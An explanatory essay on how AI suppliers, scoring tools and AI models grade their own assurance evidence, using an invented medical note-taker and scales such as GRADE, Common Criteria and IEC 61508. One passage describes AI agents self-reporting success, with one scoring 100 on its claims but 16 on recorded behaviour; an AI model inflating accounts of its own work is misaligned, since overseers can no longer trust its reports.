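# Self-graded evidence tiers in AI assurance

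## What it means for a system to grade its own evidence

Assurance means using evidence and argument to give other people justified confidence in a claim about a system. Buyers can rarely examine an AI system themselves, so they depend on what others tell them. Many assurance schemes rank the supporting evidence so that readers can distinguish, for example, a claim backed by a test that outsiders repeated from one backed by a sentence in a brochure. Often, though, the system's provider chooses the rank for its own evidence.

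Take an invented product, Wardnote, an AI system that listens to a doctor's appointment and writes the medical note. Its supplier has a safety page with three lines on it:

- "We delete recordings within 24 hours." *Verified*
- "Notes never include a medicine that nobody mentioned." *Tested*
- "Wardnote works equally well for patients with strong accents." *Stated*

Each line is a claim, a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. Evidence is whatever bears on whether the claim is true. Suppose that for the first claim, an engineer checked the storage settings once and saw a deletion timer set to 24 hours. For the second, the supplier's staff compared 400 notes with the recordings and found no invented medicine. For the third, there is only the sales team's conviction. The assessor decides how good the evidence is and gives it a grade. Here the supplier wrote the claims,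 gathered the evidence and chose the grades.

Even when a mark is honest, a reader who sees only the word "tested" can't tell how limited the evidence is. The engineer saw a setting but did not see a deletion happen. If the 400 notes were typical, finding no errors among them is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true error rate of about 3/400, or 0.75%. At that rate, a clinic that writes 2,000 notes a month could file 15 a month with a phantom medicine in them.

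Wardnote's marks are evidence tiers, which rank evidence by how strongly it supports a claim. An assurance level instead ranks how rigorous an assessment was or had to be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for instance, proposes four such levels for leading AI companies. The lowest is an audit that typically takes a few weeks and is done mostly through the interface that outside programs use to reach a model, while the third is a multi-year engagement with access to the model's internals. A risk class ranks how much harm a system could do, whatever the quality of the evidence about it. Wardnote belongs in a higher risk class than an app that names recipes, even if nobody has tested the recipe app.

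### Who assesses

*Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing assessed. A first-party assessment, or self-assessment, comes from whoever provides the thing, such as a used-car seller who says the brakes are fine. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in it, such as a buyer who test-drives the car. A third-party assessment comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the thing, such as a testing station that is neither selling the car nor looking to buy it.

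Hiring an outsider does not by itself change an assessment's category. A mechanic who works on the seller's behalf and under the seller's control still performs a first-party assessment, while the same mechanic working for the buyer performs a second-party one. ISO/IEC also count consumer-protection regulators as second parties because they represent users, although most people would consider a government inspector clearly an outsider.

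An audit means gathering information about something and evaluating it objectively against requirements set beforehand, as when an accountant checks a sports club's books against the club's spending rules. The definition doesn't specify who does the checking, so a company's internal audit counts, even though it is first-party.

Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency owns the Energy Star label found on refrigerators and relies on independent certifiers to keep it trustworthy, according to *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST. When the supplier makes the statement itself, the proper term is a declaration. "Self-certification" is therefore a contradiction in terms, but it is a common one. *AgentStripes* (Naik,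 Poudel and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for rating AI agents, lists a badge for open-source software that project maintainers obtain by certifying themselves.

Accreditation is one level further up. An authoritative body formally recognises that an assessor is competent and impartial, so someone has examined the toy-testing laboratory as well as the toys. The chain has to stop somewhere, and Carnahan and Phelps note that accreditation bodies issue a first-party statement that they meet the standard for accreditation bodies, though their peers may also review them.

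### Three meanings of "the system grades itself"

The phrase covers three situations, and Wardnote could show all of them at once.

In the plainest case, the developer grades its own product, as Wardnote's supplier does on its safety page. Many published test scores for AI models also come from the models' developers. Evaluation Cards, a website that collects such scores from many organisations, advises policymakers to read a company's result on a safety benchmark as "a claim, not an audited fact". Only about 3% of the scores it collects come with complete documentation of the test setup. For nearly all the others, an outsider repeating the test would have to guess some of the details.

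An assurance tool can also grade the records that its owner or customer supplies. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, runs a public registry in which cloud providers answer a security questionnaire about themselves. In June 2025 it added Valid-AI-ted, a tool that uses a language model to score those answers and awards a badge to providers that pass. The submitter gets the detailed scores privately. Members of the association may resubmit as often as they like and other providers up to ten times, so a provider may earn its badge on the first attempt or the ninth. The association's chief executive, Reavis (2025), in *Valid-AI-ted*, presents a high score as a sign that the answers are complete and good. That is useful to a buyer who would otherwise have to read hundreds of uneven questionnaires. But a provider can raise its score by improving its answers without improving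 its security. Reavis hopes that the tool will later draw directly on system settings and audit logs, which would partly fix this problem. The scheme now covers AI services too, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* reserves its second level for third-party assurance.

A tool of this kind can do more harm when it also helps create the records. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for two common security attestations and steering customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. Delve denies this and says that its materials are standard templates and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions.

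In the remaining case, an AI model grades its own work. Suppose Wardnote ends every note with the line "checked against the recording", and the same model writes both the note and that line. Similarly, a coding agent may report that it has fixed a bug and that all the tests pass. Agent Maturity Compass, an open-source tool for scoring AI agents, has a tier for such claims and gives them a weight of 0.4, compared with 1.0 for behaviour that the tool itself recorded as the agent worked. Its makers advertise an agent that scored 100 out of 100 on claims and 16 on recorded behaviour. That result comes from one agent, in a test run by people promoting their own product, so it deserves about as much trust as Wardnote's safety page.

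In each of these situations, the grade depends on the same source as the evidence, so an error in one easily carries over into the other. A supplier that forgot about accents when planning its tests will probably forget about them when grading the results. The scoring tool has no way to detect a false answer written in good prose. A model that transcribed a doctor's "fifteen" milligrams as "fifty" may make the same mistake on the second pass. The result is over-grading, which means assigning a higher tier than the evidence warrants, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

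The remedies differ, however. A developer has a sale at stake and usually knows more than it publishes, so making it publish more would help. A scoring tool can be impartial and still lack information about everything outside the upload, so it needs independent access to the system. Disclosure does little when a model has not detected its own error, so someone else has to listen to the recording.

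### Producing evidence and grading it

A supplier can reasonably test its own product, since it has the system, the logs and the people who understand them. Carnahan and Phelps distinguish testing, which develops information about whether a product meets its requirements, from a statement that it does. Manufacturers' in-house laboratories do much of this testing, and their results can be used in a supplier's declaration or an outside certifier's decision.

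So Wardnote's 400 notes are the same whoever grades them. If the supplier gave the notes and recordings to an independent laboratory and let it choose between "stated", "tested" and "verified", the evidence would still be first-party, but the grade would be third-party. The reverse arrangement, in which outsiders produce the evidence and the supplier grades it, is easy to overlook. For example, a supplier can pay outside experts to attack its product, receive a long and critical report, and then choose "verified" based on that report.

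Some recent proposals for AI build the separation in. Srivastava's *R-BED* (2026) records the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the decision to deploy separately. It also gives evidence an independence level, starting at I0 for assessment by the team that built the system. Naik and colleagues go further and don't let the assessor choose the tier. In their scheme, language models rate the quality of each safeguard from 0 to 3, while a fixed rule sets the evidence level by where the supporting quotation was found: E1 for documentation, E2 for code or configuration, and higher levels only for evidence from actual runs. A strong safeguard described only in the manual gets a 3 for quality and an E1 for evidence. Developers may assess themselves, but the report must label the result first-party.

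Neither scheme has been validated. In the trial of AgentStripes, language models judged the same evidence about 30 public agents twice and gave 27 the same level both times. When the evidence changed, only 11 of 22 stayed at the same level. Whoever selects the evidence can therefore change the grade, and a supplier keeps that power if it chooses what an outside assessor sees. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) addresses this by having outsiders rate each stage of a system's development from 1 to 4 and give a stage a 1 if lack of access prevents them from rating some part of it. One such stage lowers the whole system's rating to 1. Under this rule, a supplier gains nothing by withholding unfavorable evidence, provided that the assessors know it should exist.

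### What each side contributes

In March 2024, after inviting public comment, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US agency for telecommunications policy, compared self-assessment with independent assessment. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) says that self-assessment has better access to the relevant material and improves how a company manages risk, at least where managers care about the findings. NTIA also expected that independent assessments would usually start from self-assessments, since outsiders need documentation to work from. A software trade group warned that companies would make their internal assessments less thorough if they had to publish them.

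NTIA concluded that self-assessments were unlikely to be enough. Companies may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would, and they often keep the results private. One commenter, the engineers' association IEEE, called it "a clear conflict of interest" to let developers certify their own software. Independent evaluation checks management's view and gives the public a reason to believe the result. In 2024 it lacked settled criteria for audits and auditors, so NTIA wanted auditors to disclose their scope and methods. A companion chapter, NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), put the burden of proof on the companies that release AI systems. NTIA saw promise in voluntary certification by independent bodies but thought it impractical to require certification of every AI system.

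NTIA was weighing submissions, some of them from parties with a stake in the answer. It cited mostly industry associations, whose members would face outside auditors, for its finding that internal evaluation was then more mature than external evaluation. The finding may still have been right. Later research supports NTIA's view that each kind of assessment needs the other. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers' own reporting scored close to zero on environmental impact, privacy and labour. Third-party evaluators filled some of the gaps, but their work was limited without disclosure from the developers.

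### What the mark is worth

The word "verified", which appears on Wardnote's page, means very different things in different systems. ISO/IEC define verification as confirming that something is true by means of objective evidence, but their definition does not specify who does the confirming. On Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, a feature of the main website for sharing AI models, a "verified" badge means that the test ran on the company's own computing service, with a cryptographic token to prove it. Evaluation Cards' *Get a verified checkmark* offers a tick to organisations that submit results through their official account, so the tick confirms who sent the numbers but not whether they are accurate. In *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), a draft internet standard for registering AI agents, a "Verified" agent has passed a cryptographic check at registration, and a separate score covers its behaviour.

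A self-chosen mark is sometimes good enough. Carnahan and Phelps say that a supplier's own declaration generally suffices where a faulty product would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with one. *U.S. Conformity Assessment System*, a guide to American practice, adds that assessment heavier than the risk calls for raises prices and delays products. But a phantom medicine in a patient's record is more than a small harm, so a clinic deciding whether to buy Wardnote needs to find out how much more often this supplier's "verified" claims hold up than its "stated" ones. That difference determines what the mark is worth now. If the supplier marks everything "verified", the mark is worth nothing. The clinic also needs to find out what would make the mark worth more: a different assessor, a rule that leaves the assessor less choice, or a real chance that somebody will repeat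 the check and that a false mark will have consequences for the supplier.

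## How tiered evidence ratings are built

Medicine, computer security and industrial safety have used tiered scales for two decades or more, and researchers proposed several for AI in 2026. All of these scales reduce documents and test results to one word or number, and all leave the assessor some discretion, though how much depends on the scale's design.

### What a tier can rank

Suppose a chemical plant needs a valve that shuts off the inflow when a tank is about to overflow. A number attached to that valve could rank any of four things:

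- **Possible harm.** A toxic spill can kill people, so the valve belongs in a high risk class.
- **Rigour demanded.** Because of that harm, the plant's tender may call for a demanding level of design and testing.
- **Strength of evidence.** Ten thousand trial closures support "the valve works" better than ten do.
- **Confidence in the assessment.** An assessor who repeated the trials deserves more trust than one who only read the manual, even if both write "pass".

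Greater harm usually leads to stricter demands, and stricter demands usually produce more evidence, so the four tend to rise together and people mistake one for another. The most dangerous mistake is to treat a high required rigour as proof of safety. Engineers rank safety equipment by safety integrity level, or SIL. A tender that specifies "SIL 3 required" means that the valve must make a spill at least a thousand times less likely, but it doesn't show whether any valve on the market does so. The engineering company ABB therefore treats SIL verification, the demonstration that equipment meets its target, as a separate job from setting the target.

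TechTarget's *Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL)* explains that a product's level shows how thoroughly evaluators tested it, and that the functions they tested differ from product to product. Readers can therefore mistake a higher level for better protection, when a firewall that only logs intruders can have a higher level than one that blocks them.

Two AI schemes use the same symbols for different things. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers robots and other AI with a physical body, ranks trustworthiness from T0 to T5, so T4 is a good rating. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) uses T0 to T4 for an AI agent's autonomy. T4 in that scheme is closer to a warning, because it means nobody approves the agent's actions as they happen.

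Hsu and colleagues rate assurance on a separate scale from autonomy. At Level 1, a bank describes its agent using its own documents. At Level 2, the bank tests the agent, and at Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs the tests. An agent can therefore be rated T4 for autonomy and Level 1 for assurance, the combination a bank supervisor would most want to notice.

### Six decisions behind a scale

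The designer of a scale first chooses the unit to grade, such as a claim, a product version or a whole organisation. Hsu and colleagues grade a deployment, which consists of one agent and its model version, tools, access rights and accountable owner, because an agent with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from the same agent with live credentials. An assessor who may choose what the unit includes can raise a grade without improving anything. For example, the supplier of Wardnote, the invented note-taking system, could grade only notes from quiet rooms and leave out those from noisy wards.

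The next step is to write the criteria. "Adequately tested" leaves nearly everything to the assessor's judgment, far more than "an outside laboratory repeated the test on 1,000 notes." A supplier can meet some seemingly firm criteria on paper but not in practice. For example, tier T2 in the banking scheme requires a person to approve every material action, but reviewers may accept everything by reflex. Hsu and colleagues would check the approval logs as well as the settings, and would count such an agent as T3. They also suggest occasionally inserting harmless wrong proposals to see how many the reviewers catch.

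The designer also needs rules for moving a rating up or down. Some scales use gates, where a system must meet every requirement for a level to pass. Others start from a default grade and add or subtract steps for particular strengths and defects. Gates leave less room for lenient grading, but adjustments can account for a problem that nobody foresaw when writing the requirements.

A rating scheme needs a rule for missing evidence. If it scores only the evidence it receives, Wardnote's supplier does best by never testing on patients with strong accents. Hsu and colleagues require every important entry to show its source, and they allow "absent" as an answer. They also keep conflicts visible, for instance when a policy promises read-only access but the agent's credential allows it to write. The remaining loophole is that a supplier can hide a gap by labelling it "not applicable".

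A combination rule then turns many grades into one. It can take the average, the lowest grade or a sum of risks. It can also set floors, which are minimum conditions that high grades elsewhere cannot offset. In the banking scheme, one failed safety floor blocks the whole profile, however good the agent's average performance.

Finally, a grade needs an expiry rule, based on a date or an event. Hsu and colleagues set a validity period and also list changes that void the profile, such as a new area of use, the removal of a critical control or a model update that can alter tested behaviour. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* leaves expiry to the rules for each field of use, which should state when to reassess, downgrade, suspend or renew a level. The party that decides whether a change is big enough to count is often the one with the most to lose from a new assessment.

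### GRADE: a starting level and reasons to move

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system for rating how certain reviewers can be about a treatment's effect. Cochrane, a network that publishes reviews of medical research, has adopted it. Reviewers rate the whole body of evidence for each outcome separately, so the same drug may have high-certainty evidence for preventing strokes and low-certainty evidence about kidney damage.

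GRADE rates evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. A high rating means that the reviewers are very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate, while a very low rating means they think the two probably differ substantially. According to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, evidence from randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, starts at high. Observational evidence starts at low, because people who receive a treatment may differ from those who don't in ways that nobody measured.

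Reviewers can lower the rating for five reasons:

- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers ran the studies
- inconsistency, when studies disagree
- indirectness, when the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from the ones in question
- imprecision, when there are too few patients or events to pin down the effect
- publication bias, when unfavourable studies have probably stayed in a drawer

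Reviewers lower a rating by one level for a serious problem and two for a very serious one, as in the table that the RECOVER Initiative uses for its guidelines on resuscitating animals. They may also raise a rating, though they rarely do, if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it. NHMRC's *Assessing certainty of evidence*, an Australian government guide, points out that a rating can't fall below very low, however many defects there are.

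Suppose two small randomised trials in adults find that a drug prevents migraines, and the question is whether to give it to children. Under GRADE, the evidence starts at high, loses one level for indirectness and one for imprecision, and ends at low. A reviewer who thinks age makes little difference would rate it moderate. GRADE allows this disagreement but requires both reviewers to give their reasons, so a reader can see which judgement they disagree on.

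Reviewers usually set the overall rating at the lowest rating among the outcomes that are critical to the decision, so their choice of critical outcomes can change it substantially. If the evidence on kidney damage is low-certainty and reviewers stop classifying that outcome as critical, the overall rating may rise to high with no new data.

The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) separates certainty about an effect from the strength of a recommendation. For example, a doctor may strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if the patient will otherwise die. In *What is GRADE?*, the GRADE Working Group asks people to say they used GRADE only if they met a list of criteria, so that the label doesn't come to cover many private variants.

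### Common Criteria: seven gates

Common Criteria (2022) is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Evaluators in licensed laboratories examine a product against a "security target", a document that lists the security functions the product is supposed to have. The standard's seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, rank how thorough that examination was.

| Level | Name | Main addition | Attacker the product must resist |
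|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Independent tests, feasible without the developer's help | Basic; evaluators search only for publicly known weaknesses |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | The developer's test results and basic design | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage and controls on the development environment | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Source code or its equivalent | Enhanced-basic |
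| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Semi-formal design descriptions and a modular structure | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A formal model of selected security policies | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Formal analysis of the design, with every developer test result confirmed | High |

Each evaluation assurance level (EAL) is a package of components, and a product must satisfy all of them. A developer may add components to a level but must justify each one. The standard does not recognise an "EAL4 minus" for a product that lacks one component, which makes it hard for developers to inflate their own ratings.

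The discretion comes earlier, in the security target. A developer who claims few functions gives the evaluators little to find fault with. At EAL1 the security target may list the functions without deriving them from the threats the product will face. Evaluators also have some choice, because from EAL2 to EAL6 they confirm only a selection of the developer's test results. Even a fairly high grade from an independent laboratory thus depends partly on tests the developer ran.

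A low level is not necessarily a bad sign, because the scale balances assurance against cost. EAL4 is the highest level likely to be affordable for an existing product line, and in practice EAL7 is feasible only for products with a narrow security function. The standard separates assurance at the end of an evaluation from maintaining that assurance in use, so an EAL by itself describes the product as it was evaluated.

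### IEC 61508: levels with failure targets

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC 61508, 2010) gives each of its four levels a number. If a plant needs a safety function no more than once a year, the number is the average probability that it fails when needed. For a function in frequent or continuous use, the number is the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

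| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

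Suppose the chemical tank would overflow once in 10 years without the valve, and the plant will tolerate one overflow in 2,000 years. The valve must reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000/10 = 200, so it may fail at most 0.5% of the times the plant needs it. That limit falls within SIL 2, according to a reference chart from the equipment maker PR electronics.

The arithmetic is strict, but it depends on a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, which IEC 61508 does not fix. If the plant's operator accepts one overflow in 800 years, the factor drops to 80 and the target drops to SIL 1. IEC also offers several methods for determining the level. One is a matrix with qualitative severity categories, and someone must decide which category a spill belongs in. One safeguard is that, in the typical arrangement ABB describes, the plant's operator sets the target and the supplier has to meet it.

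The standard also limits how reliable an operator can claim the tank's ordinary controls are, since claiming that they almost never fail could lower the valve's target. Unless those controls also follow the standard, nobody may claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for them, or about one every 11 years.

The supplier needs more than a low calculated failure rate to show that the valve meets its target. ABB also lists conditions on the system's architecture and its "systematic capability", which is how well the design process guards against built-in mistakes. Suppose a complex controller has a calculated failure probability of 0.5%, good enough for SIL 2, and 80% of its failures are harmless or detected. Under PR electronics' chart, it qualifies only for SIL 1 unless it has a backup channel. But the standard has an alternative route based on field data, and a supplier whose data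 qualify can use it to reach SIL 2 without a backup in low-demand use.

Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* instructs engineers to add the hourly failure rates of parts that form a chain. For example, a machine guard might consist of a sensor, a controller and a switch, each with 4 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Each part is within the SIL 2 range, but their total of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ is only SIL 1, so a chain can rank below its weakest part.

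These figures describe random hardware faults. Software doesn't wear out, and its errors come from design, so a SIL for software reflects how carefully engineers developed it. A supplier therefore can't convert an AI model's measured error rate into a SIL by looking it up in the table.

### An AI rating capped by the weakest stage

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, outside assessors mark 41 items, such as technical feasibility and monitoring, once for the process that the team followed and once for the outcome. The marks are 1 for lagging, 2 for basic, 3 for intermediate and 4 for industry-leading. Fixed rules convert these 82 marks into a rating for each of five stages of the system's life:

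- 1 if lack of access prevents the assessors from marking some item
- 2 if they can mark everything but at least one item is lagging
- 3 if the lowest mark is basic
- 4 if every item is at least intermediate

A system's overall rating is its lowest stage rating. Item marks and stage ratings are easy to confuse because an item marked 1 produces a stage rated 2. A system can earn the top rating, which refers to "state-of-the-art industry standards", without any industry-leading marks.

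A simplified system with four stages rated 4, 4, 4 and 1 shows the effect of the combination rule. The average is 13/4 = 3.25, which suggests a good system with a minor flaw. The weakest-stage rule gives 1. If the stage rated 1 is testing that no outsider has seen, then 1 is the better summary, because good planning can't make up for unseen tests. The average is also dubious because it treats a stage that outsiders couldn't examine as having low quality, when it may be excellent or terrible.

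The weakest-stage rule also has drawbacks. Ratings of 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 1 produce the same headline grade, so a company that opens up three of four hidden stages gets no credit in that grade, although the scheme's report does list the stages separately. A single item wrongly marked as lagging also caps the whole system at 2. If assessors made this error 2% of the time, independently for each item, the chance of at least one among 82 marks would be 1 − 0.98⁸², or about 81%. Both the assessor and the company will therefore scrutinize the lowest mark, and pressure to be generous will be strongest there.

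Assessors have discretion over the marks but not over how the marks are converted. For organisational feasibility, for example, a system is basic if it aligns with "some" existing best practices and intermediate if it aligns with "most". Three of the six experts the researchers interviewed thought errors could arise, for instance because assessors would judge inconsistently. The trials covered only two systems, and the researchers did not collect data on outcomes such as model performance. If the researchers had strictly applied their rule on missing access, both systems would probably have received a 1.

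### Levels that follow the measurements

Ferrario (2026), in *A Methodology for Auditable Trustworthiness Levels in AI Lifecycle Governance*, proposes levels that can change as a system changes. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, set out how such levels work. The provider begins with a trustworthiness profile, which is a list of dimensions such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight, each with a method for measuring it. The measurements at time *t* form a list of numbers, **m**(*t*). A level function *L* then assigns that list to one of a fixed number of levels:

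*T*(*t*) = *L*(**m**(*t*))

In a toy example, accuracy is the only dimension and the cut-offs are 0.68 and 0.9. A system with an accuracy of 0.93 is at level 3 and stays there if it slips to 0.91, but at 0.89 it drops to level 2. Each level covers a range of accuracies, called a plateau, which keeps small fluctuations from triggering a reassessment every week.

When a rating has several dimensions, someone has to decide which combinations deserve which level. Ferrario's method learns this from labelled examples using a decision tree, a series of simple questions such as "is accuracy above 0.9?". Anyone can trace why a system received its level. But the tree reproduces the judgement of whoever labelled the examples, including any tendency to let high accuracy make up for weak oversight.

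Ferrario adds two warning signs for changes within a level: the boundary margin, which shows how close a system is to a cut-off, and profile drift, which shows how far its measurements have moved. Ferrario and Hatherley would have the provider tell users about an update once the drift since launch exceeds a threshold, even if the level is the same. Suppose Wardnote starts with an accuracy of 0.95 overall and 0.93 for patients with strong accents, and an update changes these to 0.96 and 0.91. Both remain above 0.9, so the level stays the same. The simplest measure of drift adds up the sizes of the changes, 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03. The provider would have to tell the clinic about the update if the threshold were 0.02, but not if it were 0.05. Because drift is always measured from the launch version, a provider can't avoid telling users about a large change by splitting it into small updates.

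Ferrario and Hatherley accept that no single method determines the right measures, cut-offs or thresholds, and they want providers to justify these choices case by case and document them. The grade then follows mechanically, so a provider that wants a flattering grade has to make choices that will produce one. Ferrario has illustrated the grading method only on synthetic data, so it is unknown how real providers would choose.

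### Where the grader can still choose

All of these scales rely on the grader's judgement, but at different stages. Choices made after the results are in are riskier, because the grader can see which option gives the better grade. Earlier choices are safer only if the grader can't predict the results, and a supplier grading its own product often knows the product's weak spots before any formal test.

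| Decision | Choice left to the grader | Usually made |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Which functions go into a Common Criteria security target | Before the results |
| Criteria | Which measures and cut-offs go into Ferrario's profile | Before |
| Criteria | Whether practice matches "some" or "most" of a standard in the third-party AI scheme | After |
| Target | How much risk is tolerable under IEC 61508 | Before |
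| Movement | Whether a defect is "serious" in GRADE | After |
| Missing evidence | Whether a gap counts as absent, inaccessible or not applicable | After |
| Combination | Which outcomes are critical in GRADE | Before, if reviewers follow a plan |
| Expiry | Whether a change is large enough to void a grade | After |

### A benchmark on a model that no longer runs

Suppose an independent laboratory runs a well-documented test of Wardnote on 10,000 recorded appointments and finds 12 notes with a phantom medicine, an error rate of 0.12%. A month later the supplier replaces the underlying model but keeps the "Verified" rating on its safety page, even though the laboratory tested the previous model.

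GRADE is meant for medical treatments, but its categories fit the problem well. The 10,000 recordings are enough to address imprecision, but the evidence is still indirect because it concerns a different model. If reviewers initially rated the benchmark evidence high, they would lower it to moderate or low, depending on how similar they thought the two models were. GRADE ratings have no expiry date, and ratings for drugs seldom need one, because a dose of aspirin is the same substance from year to year.

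Under Common Criteria, an evaluation applies to a uniquely identified product. When the product changes, the old version keeps its level, and the new one has none until someone evaluates it or extends the assurance through a maintenance process. IEC 61508 requires engineers to analyse the change's impact and then return to whichever earlier phase the change affects. Hsu and colleagues would ordinarily treat the profile as void, since a new model can alter the behaviour the laboratory tested. The supplier could still issue a Level 1 profile for the new model, clearly marked as an assertion.

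The third-party AI scheme's report states when the assessors reviewed the system, but no rule withdraws the rating later. If the assessors came back and found that the supplier had tested nothing before the update, they would mark maintenance as lagging and rate the whole system 2. If the supplier had tested the new model but refused to show the results, they would rate it 1. The ranking rewards openness, but it can place a careless supplier above a secretive one whose product may be safer.

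In Ferrario and Hatherley's framework, the new model has no level until somebody measures it. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) discusses a related test for whether an AI system remains the same system over time, which requires it to keep the same function, trustworthiness profile and level. Wardnote's supplier can't show that the system passes this test by pointing to an unchanged product name, because nobody knows the new model's level. Running the new model on the same 10,000 recordings would measure it, provided that the supplier hasn't used them for training. Until then, an accurate label would be "Verified for the previous model; current model untested".

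## Why a self-assigned grade tends to be too high

Nobody has to think that Wardnote's supplier is a crook to expect its grades to run high. The argument needs only four premises:

1. The grader gains from a high grade.
2. The criteria leave the grader some discretion.
3. Readers can't cheaply check the grade.
4. The expected penalty for a wrong grade is small.

If all four premises are true, a supplier that picks the higher tier when in doubt will win more sales than a stricter rival and will rarely be penalized for it. This conclusion is about averages and doesn't prove any particular grade wrong. Each premise fails in some settings, so some self-assigned grades deserve trust.

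### Little to gain, or little to choose

Inflating a grade may bring no gain if nobody outside the company sees it. If Wardnote's engineers grade their evidence to decide which tests to run next month, an inflated grade only misdirects their own work. In game-theoretic terms, the sender and the receiver of the message have common interests, and Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that a fully honest exchange is then possible. The incentive to inflate returns once the same grade appears on the safety page or affects the engineers' bonuses. A team that wants money to repair a weak component instead has a reason to grade its evidence too low.

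A strict rule can remove most of the supplier's discretion over its grade. Naik and colleagues, for example, set the evidence level by where a quotation was found, so a supplier can't get a higher level by interpreting its own manual generously. It would have to misstate a fact, which is riskier and, for most people, harder to do with a clear conscience. But a strict rule also gives the supplier more reason to be selective about its evidence. If "tested" requires 400 notes without an error, the supplier can still choose which notes to include.

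### What a reader can infer from a claim

Suppose 100 suppliers sell note-taking systems, and the 40 that deserve the top tier all claim it. How useful that claim is to a reader depends on how many of the other 60 also make it.

| Undeserving suppliers that claim the top tier | Share of claims that are true | Share if a check rejects 80% of false claims and no true ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
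| Half (30) | 40/70 = 57% | 40/46 = 87% |
| All (60) | 40/100 = 40% | 40/52 = 77% |

When everyone claims the top tier, the reader should expect 40% of the claims to be true, the same as without the scale. In the middle row, an imperfect check misses six false claims but still raises the share of true claims in the top tier from 57% to 87%.

The 40 honest suppliers have the most to gain from such a check. Without it, buyers discount their claims because of what other companies do, and better evidence doesn't help the honest suppliers if buyers see only the grade.

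### Grades as cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk when anyone can send it without effort or penalty, whatever it says. A self-assigned "Verified" comes close to this if nobody checks it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a well-informed sender whose message influences a receiver's decision. In every equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth. Under further assumptions, the messages can be more informative when the two sides want more similar things.

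A standard example, which Wolitzky works through, shows how this limits a tiered scale. A product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer wants to estimate it correctly, while the supplier wants the buyer's estimate to be too high by an amount *b*. A supplier exactly on the border between two tiers must be indifferent between them, because otherwise suppliers just below the border would claim the higher tier. If θₙ is the nth border, this condition gives:

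θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4*b*

If suppliers have a bias of *b* = 0.1, the scale can have at most two tiers, 0 to 0.3 and 0.3 to 1. The boundary is at 0.3 because a supplier with that quality wants the buyer to believe 0.4, which is halfway between the tiers' averages of 0.15 and 0.65. Even if a standards body publishes a five-tier scale, buyers will get at most two tiers' worth of information from it. With *b* = 0.01 there can be up to seven tiers, and from *b* = 0.25 upwards the grades carry no information. Each tier is 4*b* wider than the one below it, so the highest grade is the least precise.

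That supplier at least wants the buyer's estimate to stay near the truth. A supplier that wants the sale whatever the product's quality can't convey anything by praising the product, but it may still be believable when it compares two of its own products. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller earns the same from either of two goods, and the buyer will buy at most one. If the seller says which is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the seller has no reason to lie. By the same logic, Wardnote's supplier could credibly say that its evidence is stronger for routine check-ups than for emergency wards, provided it doesn't care which customers it gets. Wolitzky warns that this result may be fragile, because a small preference for one sale over the other could determine what the seller says.

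### Evidence that a buyer can check

The outcome is very different if buyers can verify a statement afterwards and the seller therefore can't lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling closed boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller's statements must be true but can be as vague as it likes. If it says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If it says nothing, they assume the box is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does best by giving the true number, even though no law requires it.

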